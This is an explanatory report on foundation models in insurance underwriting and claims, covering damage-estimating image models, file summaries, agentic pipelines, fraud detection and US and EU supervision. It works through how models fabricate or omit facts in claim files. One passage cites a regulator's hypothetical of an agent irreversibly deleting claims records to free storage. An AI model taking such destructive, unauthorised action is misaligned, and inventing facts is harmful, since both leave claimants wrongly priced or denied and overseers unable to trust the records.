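# Oversight of Foundation Models in Insurance Claims and Underwriting

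## Insurance decisions, foundation models and the bodies that supervise them

Under an insurance contract, a company collects a premium and promises to pay for a defined loss if it happens. To keep that promise and stay solvent, the insurer has to decide whom to cover, what to charge, whether the policy covers a loss and what the loss is worth. Insurers have used statistical models for parts of this work for decades. They now also use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. These can extract a diagnosis from a medical report, describe a photograph of a dented door or summarise a file of letters. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, or EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. The risk they cited most was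 "hallucination", a term that covers several kinds of error. A check that catches one kind can miss another.

### One household, from application to payment

When an American couple apply to insure a house they have bought, the insurer combines their application with information from sources such as credit bureaus and databases of past claims. The next steps are underwriting and rating, which *Regulatory Resources for Consumers on Personal Lines Pricing and Underwriting* (2023) explains using car insurance as its example. The document comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators draft common standards. In underwriting, the insurer assesses how risky the applicants are, groups them with similar applicants and decides whether to insure them. In rating, it sets a price for each group from characteristics called rating factors. For a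 house, these include past claims and, in states that allow it, a credit-based insurance score, which predicts things like the likelihood and size of a claim.

In 2026 hail breaks the couple's roof. They report the loss and the insurer opens a claim file, which will hold every photograph, report, letter, invoice and note on the claim. An adjuster checks whether the policy covers hail, finds out what happened and estimates the cost of the damage.

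That figure can depend on the roof's age. According to the same NAIC guide, some policies pay only "actual cash value", the replacement cost less depreciation, for roofs over a certain age. Suppose a new roof costs $20,000, the deductible is $1,000, the age limit is 15 years and the insurer depreciates roofs evenly over 25 years. The couple receive $19,000 if their roof is 12 years old, but only $4,600 if the adjuster believes it is 18.

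A program or an adjuster may flag the claim for possible fraud, perhaps because a photograph seems to predate the storm. The file then goes to investigators, who question the couple, check receipts and either clear the claim or give the insurer grounds to refuse it. The flag is only a suspicion, but the investigation takes up the couple's time even when it clears them.

The insurer must be able to justify a refusal to insure, a price, a denial, a reduced offer or a long delay, because these affect the couple directly. Internal steps, such as a summary prepared for the adjuster or the fraud flag itself, carry few legal duties of their own. The law regulates them mainly through the decisions that rest on them. Insurers are using foundation models mostly for these internal steps. In EIOPA's survey, 64% of the reported uses of generative AI were back-office tools, including tools that extract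 data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports.

### Predictive, generative and agentic systems

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, sorted insurers' AI systems into three kinds at a regulators' meeting in August 2026. The minutes appear in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

A predictive system takes in set fields (the age of the house, the postcode, the number of past claims) and returns a score, a class, a price or a flag. The main tool in insurance pricing is the generalised linear model, a formula that combines the effects of rating factors by adding or multiplying them. It typically fails by being wrong on average for some group of customers, or by becoming wrong through model drift, as new customers and new weather come to differ from the data behind the formula. EIOPA's *From "Traditional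 AI" to "Generative AI"* (2025) says insurers have robust controls for such models, which made up most of the AI in use when EIOPA surveyed the market for its 2024 digitalisation report.

A generative system takes in material with no fixed form, such as a surveyor's letter or a set of photographs, and produces new content like a summary, a draft reply or a filled-in form. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers' underwriting departments mostly use AI to turn unstructured documents into structured data, and claims departments use it to write summaries for adjusters. Generative systems typically fail by producing wrong output that reads as confidently as correct output.

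An agentic system connects a model to tools and gives it a goal. The system then takes one or more actions, such as looking up a policy, updating a claim and issuing a payment. An early mistake can affect several later steps before a person can step in. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator at the same meeting, compared a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error an employee can correct, with an agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. Imsirovic said that agentic AI in insurance remains mostly in early pilots. But the tools for more ambitious uses are spreading. He cited a review by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England in which the number of servers that let an agent execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

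These categories sort systems by how they work, so the stakes can differ within a category. A generative tool that extracts an applicant's medical history carries much higher stakes than a generative research assistant for underwriters. Insurers can also combine systems from different categories. If a language model misreads a roof's age on an invoice and a pricing formula then uses that age, the formula can return the wrong price even if it passes every test its owners set.

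### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabrication is a statement that a model presents as fact without support in its source or in the world. Most people call this hallucination, but researchers define that term in slightly different ways. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the model's input and "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data. It also distinguishes hallucination from factual error, since a model whose information is merely out of date has not hallucinated. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factual fabrication, which is judged against world knowledge, from context fabrication, where the output goes beyond the source material supplied. *HAD* (2025) counts even omitted details as hallucination when the task calls for a complete account.

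The medical literature classifies errors in a way that is more useful for insurance, probably because a patient's notes resemble a claim file. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines omission as leaving out information that the reference text contains and the patient's care requires, and hallucination as adding information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counts inaccuracy, hallucination and omission as three separate errors, and its results suggest that they tend to occur in different parts of a summary.

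The couple's claim can supply an example of each error that matters here.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A model gives houses like theirs a 2% yearly chance of a burst-pipe claim, and 4% of them claim | Outcomes across many houses |
| Misreading | The roofer's invoice has the date 2014, and the extracted field has 2008 | The invoice |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a builder's letter dating the leak to the night of the storm | The full file, read against the summary |
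| Bias | Claims from their neighbourhood draw twice as many fraud flags as similar claims elsewhere, and investigators find no more fraud there | Flag rates, compared between groups |
| Fabrication | The summary mentions an inspection before the storm that found worn shingles, and no inspection took place | A search of the file for a report that is not there |

Misreading and fabrication are easy to confuse, and some cases are borderline. If the date on an invoice is illegible and the model supplies "2008" anyway, fabrication is the better name. In practice, the two differ in how they are checked. A checker can trace a misreading to a specific place in the file, but for an invented inspection she has to confirm that nothing anywhere in the file supports it. If a summary gives a roof's age and the file never mentions it, the insurer had no grounds for the number, even if it later proves right.

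### Why a score and an invented fact need different checks

An insurer has to test a model's scores as a group, because a score of 2% for one house is compatible with its pipe bursting or not bursting. If a model gives *n* houses the same probability *p*, and their claims are independent, the number of claims should be near *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 10,000 houses at 2%, that means about 200 claims, give or take 14. A count of 210 is unremarkable, but a count of 400 shows that the model is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the event occurs. Hail claims would need more care, because one storm hits a whole town. Supervisors know this kind of test well. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) describes one form of validation as comparing a model's performance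 before launch with its performance on data that arrives afterwards.

The invented inspection appears in one file, and the other 9,999 files have no bearing on whether it is true. To catch the error, a person or a second program has to compare the sentence with its source. Waiting for outcomes does not help much, because the error affects the outcome. If the insurer refuses the claim because of the worn shingles, its records will show a refusal with a plausible reason, which looks the same in a spreadsheet as a correct refusal.

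An insurer can still estimate how often its model fabricates by checking every statement in a sample of summaries. The estimate is useful but limited. If 300 sampled summaries contain no fabrication, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, that would mean up to 1,000 affected files, with no way to tell from the sample which ones they are.

### Who supervises insurers

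In the United States, the states supervise insurance. The NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024) traces this arrangement to 1869, when the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. The Court reversed itself in 1944, and a year later Congress returned regulation to the states through the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which was based on a bill the NAIC had proposed. Congress can still legislate for insurance if it does so expressly, and federal antitrust and trade law applies where states fail to regulate.

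The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC, as its *‘McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act’ Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026) explains. The NAIC is not a federal regulator, and it mainly produces shared standards, including model laws with blanks where a state inserts its own name and citations. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and states edit the text when they do. State departments then enforce the enacted law, partly through market conduct examinations, which review how an insurer treats its customers and take place on a routine cycle or after complaints.

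People still disagree about whether this patchwork works, though lately the dispute has been more about solvency than AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that, after Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the NAIC's oversight of life insurers' private investments, the NAIC replied that there was no regulatory vacuum. The day before that reply, Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, had complained that differences between state rules encourage companies to seek out the loosest one. The same concern applies wherever states write their own versions of a rule.

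In the European Union, national authorities supervise insurers under common EU law, and EIOPA works to make that supervision consistent. The EU created EIOPA after the 2008 financial crisis through *Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010* (2010), and it began work in January 2011. EIOPA issues guidelines to national authorities and firms, sends the authorities opinions and supervisory statements when their practices diverge, and runs peer reviews of their work. It can also act when an authority misapplies EU law, and in serious cases it can temporarily restrict a product. But it influences how insurers handle claims mostly through the national authorities.

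### Duties that apply whatever the tool

Insurance law still governs the decisions that AI now affects, as it did long before there were rules for AI. EIOPA noted in its 2025 article that Europe's insurance legislation applies whether or not a system counts as AI. Connecticut's regulators likewise hold insurers to the state's rating laws regardless of how rates are set. Those laws prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

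Two American model laws matter most for the couple. The NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021) covers the insurance business as a whole. It prohibits misrepresenting a policy's terms, knowingly making a false entry of a material fact in an insurer's books or reports, and discriminating unfairly. Unfair discrimination includes charging different rates for health cover to people of the same class and essentially the same hazard, and refusing to insure someone because of race, sex, religion or national origin.

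A separate statute, the NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), covers claims. Most states have adopted some version of it, according to Claims Journal (2011). The Act defines fourteen unfair practices. For example, an insurer may not knowingly misrepresent relevant facts or policy provisions to a claimant, refuse to pay without a reasonable investigation, or deny a claim without promptly giving a reasonable and accurate explanation. None of the fourteen specifically concerns fraud flags or internal summaries.

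Suppose the couple receive a denial letter citing the inspection that never took place. The explanation is inaccurate, and if the adjuster relied on the summary alone, the investigation was arguably not reasonable. But under the model act a practice is improper only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or so often that it indicates a general business practice. A single unnoticed fabrication fits neither description well. An insurer that uses a model to summarise every roof claim in the state might well meet the frequency test, but only once somebody has found and counted the fabrications.

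The word "knowingly" causes a similar problem because it is hard to say an insurer knew a statement was false when no employee had checked it. The Washington State Legislature's *Specific unfair claims settlement practices defined* also prohibits misrepresenting pertinent facts, but it omits "knowingly". Penalties under the model act are modest, at up to $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total unless the conduct was flagrant. A commissioner can also suspend an insurer's licence if it should have known it was violating the act. The model act gives the couple no right to sue, and state legislatures and courts disagree on whether their states' versions do.

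## How image models value damage

An insurer owes a claimant a reasonable investigation, which for a dented car can now consist of a few phone photographs and a program that prices the damage. The practice predates today's foundation models. CCC, an American company that sells estimating software to insurers, reported in May 2020 that the industry had begun more than 3 million estimates from photographs since 2018 (CollisionWeek, *CCC Reports Accelerated Growth of Photo Estimate and AI-Supported Claims*, 2020).

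### From photograph to payment

Suppose a driver reverses into a post. The insurer's app prompts the driver to photograph the whole car, then the damage up close, then something that identifies the vehicle. The last photo is needed because the car's exact model determines which parts fit and what they cost.

The software then checks whether the pictures are good enough, which is difficult because people disagree about what that means. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar et al., 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, on computer-rendered scenes from vehicle repair and rooftop solar installation. The models judged whether each picture met a written requirement, such as showing a dent square-on from about arm's length. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of accepted pictures that met the requirement with the share of pictures meeting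 the requirement that were accepted. A perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.61, and a single human rater scored 0.59. Bad pictures also make later analysis less reliable. When the models answered questions about a scene, they averaged 0.71 on acceptable pictures and 0.50 on the rest.

Next, the software locates the parts and the damage. A segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a category, outlines the bumper, the lamp and, separately, the damage. Where the outline of the damage overlaps that of a part, the system records damage to that part. A classifier then names the type of damage, usually from a fixed list. *CarDD* (2022), a public dataset, uses the six types that were most frequent in the statistics of the Chinese insurer Ping An: dent, scratch, crack, shattered glass, flat tyre and broken lamp.

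The system then has to turn the damage into a list of repairs. *Supporting Appraisers with AI-Powered Estimating* (Wood, 2026) describes a CCC product that fills in whether to repair or replace each part, the hours of labour, which parts to remove and refit, and where to blend new paint into the old. The insurer sets the rules for where the parts come from. If a new bumper costs $700 and takes six hours to fit and paint at $70 an hour, the insurer pays $1,120. If a shop could repair the old bumper in four hours at the same rate, the insurer would pay $280. A wrong choice between repair and replacement can therefore cost far more than a small pricing error.

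The insurer compares the total repair estimate with the value of the car. If the estimate exceeds a certain share of that value, which varies by state and insurer, the insurer declares a total loss and pays for the car instead of the repair. For a car worth $9,000 and a share of 75%, the threshold is $6,750, so the insurer would pay for repairs estimated at $6,000. But if the photographs didn't show $1,500 of damage behind the bumper, the true cost is $7,500 and the insurer should have declared a total loss. Total losses are common enough for such errors to matter. They reached a record 23% of claims in CCC's industry data, according to FenderBender's *A Deeper Look at CCC Crash Course 2026* (2026).

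The last step is payment or referral. CCC (2026) describes a design in which the estimate goes to a reinspector or, if it meets all the insurer's rules, straight to the customer or the repair shop. Such rules can check the total or the choice of parts but not whether a listed scratch is actually on the car, so an invented scratch with an ordinary price would probably pass.

Damage that an AI estimate misses tends to be discovered sooner than damage it overstates. In *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026), Mark Garrett of J.D. Power, which surveys insurance customers, says that a shop may take a car apart and discover how much the AI estimate left out. Waiting for the insurer to respond can then add five or six days. The shop has good reason to report missing damage, because it wants to be paid for the work. It has less reason to report that an estimate lists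 too much, and if the customer keeps the money and leaves the car unrepaired, no shop inspects it. An insurer that judges its model by shops' requests for more money will therefore learn mostly about damage the model missed.

### Outlines and descriptions

A purpose-built vision model learns from photographs on which people have outlined and labelled the damage. It returns an outline, a category and a confidence score. It can mistake a reflection for a dent or miss a crack, but it cannot state that the car was in an earlier accident. A general multimodal model answers in sentences, so it can describe damage outside a fixed list of categories, but it can also invent damage that isn't in the picture.

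Researchers usually score purpose-built models by average precision. A model's outline of damage counts as correct if the area it shares with a human's outline is at least a set percentage, often 50%, of the area the two cover together. The score averages precision (the share of reported damage that is real) across levels of recall (the share of real damage that the model finds), so false reports and missed damage both lower it. In the experiments for *CrashSplat* (2025), one detector design scored 75.8 out of 100 on CarDD but 51.2 on VehiDE, a larger dataset that also includes torn and missing parts. Averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%, the scores fell to 58.5 and 29.4.

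Even the better score probably overstates how well the models work in practice. CarDD's photographs came from Flickr and Shutterstock, chosen partly for image quality, and a driver at the roadside in the rain takes worse ones. The average also hides lower scores on thin, faint damage, which is the hardest to see. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) cites an earlier detector that scored 57.0 on CarDD overall, but 34.3 on scratches and 16.6 on cracks.

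Hogale and colleagues then tested general models on the same kind of photograph. A small version of Qwen-VL, an open model, identified the type of damage correctly 87.3% of the time. When asked where the damage was, it mistook reflections for damage, missed long scratches and gave inconsistent answers for nearly identical crops of a picture. The researchers also had a larger Qwen model write 100 damage reports under each of three conditions. They counted a report as containing a hallucination if human-checked outlines did not support the type or location of any damage it described.

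| What the model received | Reports asserting unsupported damage |
|---|---|
| The claimant's description only | 92% |
| The photograph only | 78% |
| The photograph with the damage outlined, plus a structured summary | 31% |

The 92% is unsurprising, since the model had no picture. The 31% is more worrying than it looks, because Hogale and colleagues seem to have used the dataset's human-checked outlines to produce these reports and then scored them against the same outlines. If so, nearly a third of the reports asserted unsupported damage even though the actual damage was already outlined on the photograph. A working system has to draw its own outlines, and their segmentation model met the 50% overlap standard for only 4% of small scratches and cracks.

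These were small models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 may well do better. Perrault and colleagues tested 26 models, including several of the strongest. The average score was 0.89 for naming the kind of damage, but 0.61 for rating its severity as minor, moderate or severe, where the best model scored 0.75. When they checked the severity results against 63 real photographs of damaged panels, the models ranked in broadly the same order. Errors in severity are expensive because the choice between repair and replacement depends heavily on it.

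Every picture in that severity test showed damage, so the test could not measure how often a model sees a dent on an intact panel. One of the solar tasks suggests that models still report defects that aren't there. The models called 75% of upright tape measures tilted. Perrault and colleagues tested whether the models had rejected the picture for some other reason and then made up a defect to justify it. They asked nine models again, requesting the verdict last or not at all, and the misreadings did not change for seven of them.

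Insurers can also combine the two approaches by training a general model further on labelled images of damage. In a case study in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), such a model classified car damage about as well as traditional models. It could also add context, such as by distinguishing minor damage to a side window from a shattered windscreen.

### The missing measurement: cost

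None of these tests compares a model's estimate with the final repair bill, which matters most to the insurer and the customer. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) came closest. It tested four models, all now old, on extracting details from 15 accident photographs. None could supply a repair cost, and they returned "N/A", which is better than a guess. GPT-4o left 31 fields blank and got 5 wrong, while the much smaller Phi-3-Vision left 27 blank and got 18 wrong.

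The accuracy figures for whole estimates come from people who build or sell the tools, and they are hard to interpret. Joe Ledbetter of Encircle, which makes a claims app, told Jergler that contractors' data is "90% more accurate" with such tools, but did not explain how that was measured. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims firm, put the accuracy of his own experimental tool at 90–95% on roofs. He also found that changing the instructions could make AI halve or triple the estimate for the same work. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the instructions that produced it, and an insurer would need to control those as carefully as the model. Wood reports that one insurer saw a "sizable jump" in estimates that appraisers approved without changes. Either better estimates or less careful review by appraisers could explain that increase.

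Two insurers' statements about automation also omit how many estimates reach customers before any employee has looked at the damage. Ping An's property and casualty arm, 平安产险 (2026), says it uses AI in more than 1,000 business scenarios and issues 93% of new motor policies automatically, but it gives no matching figure for claims settled without an adjuster. Axa UK told Insurance Post that automation speeds up straightforward claims and that customers can speak to a person at any point.

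### Roofs seen from above

After a storm, an insurer can start on roof claims before anyone inspects the roofs in person. It obtains aerial or satellite images, matches them to the addresses it covers, and has a model outline each roof and label the damage. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains that separate calculations of cost and coverage then determine the payment. The same paper suggests uses in underwriting, where a picture of a deteriorating roof might lead an insurer to require repairs before it offers cover. Images from before and after a storm can also help separate old wear from new damage, which a homeowner and their insurer might disagree about.

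*Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of two models. The first outlines the roofs, and the second labels each roof pixel as intact, partly damaged, damaged, covered by a tarpaulin or in shadow. The damage ratio is *D* / (*D* + *I*), where *D* is the area with any damage, including tarpaulins, and *I* is the intact area. The ratio excludes shadowed pixels because nobody can tell their condition.

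On aerial images of Joplin, Missouri, taken days after the 2011 tornado, the system's damage ratio differed from human annotators' by 6.66% on average, but its damaged area differed by 27.69%. The ratio was closer because some errors cancel out. Suppose a block has 1,000 square metres of damaged roof and 250 of intact roof, and the model overlooks a quarter of each. The ratio is still 80%, but the damaged area is 250 square metres short. Relief agencies can use the ratio to decide which streets to help first, but estimating repair costs requires the damaged area, because roofers charge by area.

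A claims department should be cautious about even the 6.66%. Each image tile covered a square 252 metres across, so an overestimate for one house could offset an underestimate for its neighbour. The annotators also worked from the same images as the model, so the comparison measures agreement with them rather than with an inspector on the roof. Each pixel covered 35 centimetres, far wider than a typical hail mark, so a system like this would be little help with the couple's claim unless the hail had torn the roof open.

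The system's accuracy also depends on location. When Sun and colleagues applied it to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, training it further on fewer than 100 labelled tiles cut the error in damaged area by 87%. This is encouraging for an insurer with local labels, but without them the error was nearly eight times as large.

General models come closer to purpose-built ones on satellite images of disasters than the motor results might suggest. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with the team's own system, SIREN, on images from 15 disasters. SIREN finds each building, classifies its damage and then runs a written program to count the buildings that meet a condition. For destroyed homes, its count was off by an average of 0.366 per pair of images, against 0.493 for Claude, the best of the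 alternatives on that question. However, a model that misses one destroyed house and wrongly includes an intact one would get two claims wrong with no error in its count. SIREN's bigger advantage for an insurer may be that a reviewer can see which buildings it counted.

Disagreement between models can also show which images a person should check. *DamageArbiter* (2026), a system for classifying damage in street-level photographs, uses this disagreement to select classifications for a second judgement. The paper measured overconfidence on photographs taken after Hurricane Milton in 2024 and concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a damage classifier.

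### Altered and generated photographs

Everything so far assumes that the photograph is genuine. A damage model offers little protection against fake photographs because it assesses what the picture shows, so it prices a convincing fake dent as if it were real.

Executives at an industry conference in Las Vegas warned that AI-generated fake claims were outpacing the industry's defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports similar worries among Australian insurers about doctored photographs and invented paperwork. These warnings do not establish how common such fraud is, because insurers can count only the forgeries they catch and record successful ones as ordinary paid claims.

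Some detectors judge whether a model generated the whole image, and others look for the altered region in a real photograph. Both struggle with newer fakes. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) notes that images from diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, contain fewer visible flaws than the older fakes that many detectors were built to find. *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing methods learn the patterns of particular forgeries and so struggle with new ones. Its alternative method uses a model trained only on real images to try to reconstruct the photograph, and treats the regions the model reconstructs badly as suspicious.

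An edit to a claim photograph does not prove fraud. *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) recommends its detector to insurers for finding spliced and copied regions, as well as small changes to colour, cropping and contrast. But honest customers also crop their photographs, and phones adjust colour and contrast automatically.

A forgery detector's false alarms can easily outnumber the forgeries it catches. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claim photographs are forged, and a detector catches 90% of the forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs. It flags 90 forgeries and 495 genuine photographs, so fewer than one in six flagged photographs is forged. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that one British investigations director is concerned that people are dismissing genuine claim footage as AI. An adjuster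 could settle many of these cases by inspecting the car, but 585 visits would use up much of the time that the photographs were supposed to save.

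## How language models read files and flag fraud

Apart from photographs, a claim file is mostly text, such as call notes, invoices, builders' letters and medical reports, and until recently somebody had to read it all. Insurers now use language models to summarise claim files for adjusters, extract facts for underwriters, draft letters to customers and flag inconsistencies for fraud investigators. In any of these jobs, a sentence the model invents can become a database entry that other programs treat as fact.

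### From file to prompt

A language model responds to a prompt, the text it receives with each request. To build a prompt from a claim file, software first converts the scanned pages into text. If the file is short, the software can include all of it, along with an instruction such as "summarise this claim in 300 words and list the open questions about coverage".

For longer files, or to bring in policy wordings and claims manuals, many insurers use retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the documents into passages, searches for the ones closest in meaning to the question, and adds only those to the prompt. If the search misses the builder's letter about the couple's leak, even an excellent model will leave it out of its answer.

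An insurer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the insurer's own documents. This makes answers harder to check, because the model may draw on its training rather than on retrieved passages that a reviewer can open. In EIOPA's survey, 38% of insurers used retrieval, 21% used fine-tuning and 27% used neither, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

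Travelers, a large American property and motor insurer, has gone further than most insurers by training a language model for its own business. TravelersLLM, announced in June 2026, helps with underwriting analysis and research and gives staff access to decades of company knowledge (Travelers, 2026). Travelers trained it on more than 3 million insurance documents, and every employee can use it through a system called TravAI, according to the company's careers site. The company also intends to build agentic applications on it.

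Travelers reports that the model consistently beat commercial models on tens of thousands of insurance questions, and was cheaper and faster. The announcement gives no scores and doesn't name the other models. A test of insurance knowledge is also weak evidence of how faithfully a model summarises a particular file, because a model can explain depreciation correctly and still get the age of a roof wrong.

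### Pilots and production

The NAIC surveyed American insurers about AI one line of business at a time. Its testimony to New York legislators, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance Policies* (2025), collects the main results.

| Line of business | Report published | Insurers surveyed | Use AI, plan to, or are exploring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 2022 | 193 | 88% |
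| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% |

These percentages combine insurers that run AI systems every day with insurers that are only considering them. They are also hard to compare across lines of insurance, because the life and health surveys counted generalised linear models as AI and the motor and home surveys did not.

The figures for actual use are lower. In the motor survey, 135 of the 193 insurers used AI in claims and another 20 were building models, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*. For home insurance, *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reported that 54% of companies used AI in claims and 42% used it in fraud detection. For health insurance, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gave production figures of 70%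 for fraud detection, 62% for deciding claims and 29% for prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement in advance to pay for a treatment. It is unclear from the memo whether these are shares of companies or of models.

These figures don't show how many American insurers use language models. The motor report came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the later surveys grouped language models with other kinds of AI. The NAIC's testimony lists document summarising among the uses in both underwriting and claims, but gives no count. Future figures may be clearer, because the NAIC (2026) has drafted a questionnaire for examiners with a separate column for generative and agentic models.

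Europe has better data because EIOPA asked insurers specifically about generative AI in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). In addition to the insurers already using it, mostly in proofs of concept, 23% planned to adopt it within three years. Only 84 of the 957 reported uses were agentic. Most of those were in early development, but DLA Piper notes that a few were in production, including automatic summaries of customer calls.

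A company can use one AI tool widely while still testing another. Kell (2025) reported in *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* that all 14,000 Allstate employees who investigate claims were using a custom-built AI assistant. Thirty employees were testing another tool, which listens to sales calls and reminds the agent to follow up on details such as a flooded basement. Allstate planned to extend this tool to 20,000 people.

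### Summaries for adjusters

When an adjuster opens a claim, the software sends the model all or part of the file and instructs it to state what happened, what the policy covers and what remains unsettled. The model returns a summary or answers the adjuster's questions, and the adjuster decides what to do next. Allianz, a German insurer, launched such a tool in 2024 for motor claims in Austria. Adjusters use it to ask questions about the claim file and draft emails.

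The summary of the couple's hail claim describes an invented inspection that found worn shingles. The adjuster reads this and selects "yes" for existing damage on a form he has to complete. Someone reading a sentence about an inspection might have asked for the report, but someone who sees only the "yes" won't think to ask, because it looks the same as a "yes" from an adjuster who climbed onto the roof.

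A payment program may then use the box to reduce the settlement to account for existing damage. At renewal, an underwriting program may use the same box to raise the price or require a new roof.

Records can make an error in a model's summary traceable. Mitton and Smith (2026) report in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that European insurers log prompts and outputs and check outputs for consistency. But a logged summary helps only if the value in the claims system links back to it, and that link probably doesn't exist if the adjuster typed the value in by hand.

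Agentic systems pass statements along without anyone retyping them. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which went live in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. It consists of seven agents:

- A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security.
- A coverage agent checks the policy, and a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim.
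- A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent works out the amount.
- An audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

The agents finish in under five minutes. If the weather agent reported a storm that never happened, the payout agent could calculate an amount based on that storm, and the audit agent could list the weather as confirmed. The employee would see several checks that seemed to agree but all relied on the same false report.

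The stakes here are low, and if the system invented a storm, the error would favour the customer. Missing a real storm would hurt the customer, but Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz also compares the system's outputs with the final outcomes of claims, which would expose an error that the handler corrected but not one that the handler accepted. The design will matter more if Allianz extends it to car and property damage, which it is considering.

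### Facts for underwriters

Underwriters need particular facts, which applicants rarely supply in a convenient form. A life insurer may ask an applicant's doctor for a medical report. A broker seeking cover for a warehouse may email an application, a list of buildings, a surveyor's letter and several years of claims history. The insurer's software gives the model these documents and a list of fields to fill in, such as the year of construction, the age of the roof and whether the building has sprinklers. The model returns a value for each field, and a pricing program or an underwriter then uses these values.

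When a model fills in a form, it can enter an invented fact directly into a structured field. Suppose none of the warehouse documents mentions sprinklers, but the form requires "yes" or "no" and the model returns "yes". If sprinklers earn a 20% discount on a $50,000 premium, the owner saves $10,000. But if she signed an application that the insurer had filled in with the model's answers, the insurer could argue after a fire that she misrepresented the building.

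Errors can also harm the customer immediately. If a medical report doesn't mention smoking and the model returns "former smoker", the insurer might add £10 a month to the price of a life policy. The applicant would pay an extra £3,000 over 25 years and have little reason to suspect the mistake.

An insurer can reduce the risk by letting the model answer "not stated" and requiring a page number for every value it extracts. It can also compare values with data it already holds. Allianz does this for simple claims, such as those in German pet insurance. Its software extracts details from an invoice, compares fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to employees. Allianz reports that it settled 49.7% of German pet claims fully automatically in 2025. The comparison works because Allianz already has the policy data, but an insurer that asks whether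 a warehouse has sprinklers usually has no second record to check the answer against.

The best-documented deployment in British life insurance is Aviva's tool for summarizing reports from general practitioners, some of which are more than 90 pages long (Aviva, 2025). The tool leaves out details it classifies as irrelevant and highlights the rest. An underwriter then reviews the summary and makes the decision. Aviva tested the tool for 18 months and ran 1,000 cases through it before launching it in November 2025.

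Aviva has since extended the tool to critical illness cover, which pays out when a customer is diagnosed with one of a list of serious conditions. Coverager's *Aviva expands AI underwriting tool to critical illness* reports that the tool has cut review time per case by around half, and that tests on critical illness showed accuracy similar to that for life insurance. "Similar" is hard to interpret because Aviva's launch announcement included no error rate. The time saved suggests that underwriters no longer read every page of every report. The tool is meant to spare them that reading, but they then depend on the model to select what is relevant, and an abnormal test result late in a report might be irrelevant to one condition but decisive for another.

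Aviva can also use the tool to audit applications afterwards. An auditor who relies on a new summary from the same tool might well repeat an omission that they could catch by reading the original report.

American life insurers had already automated much of their underwriting before language models arrived. In *2023 Life Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Gaffney (2023) found that 48% of the AI models in pricing and underwriting were automated and 30% used medical data. If a language model supplies medical data to an automated model, an invented diagnosis could affect a price before any underwriter sees the case.

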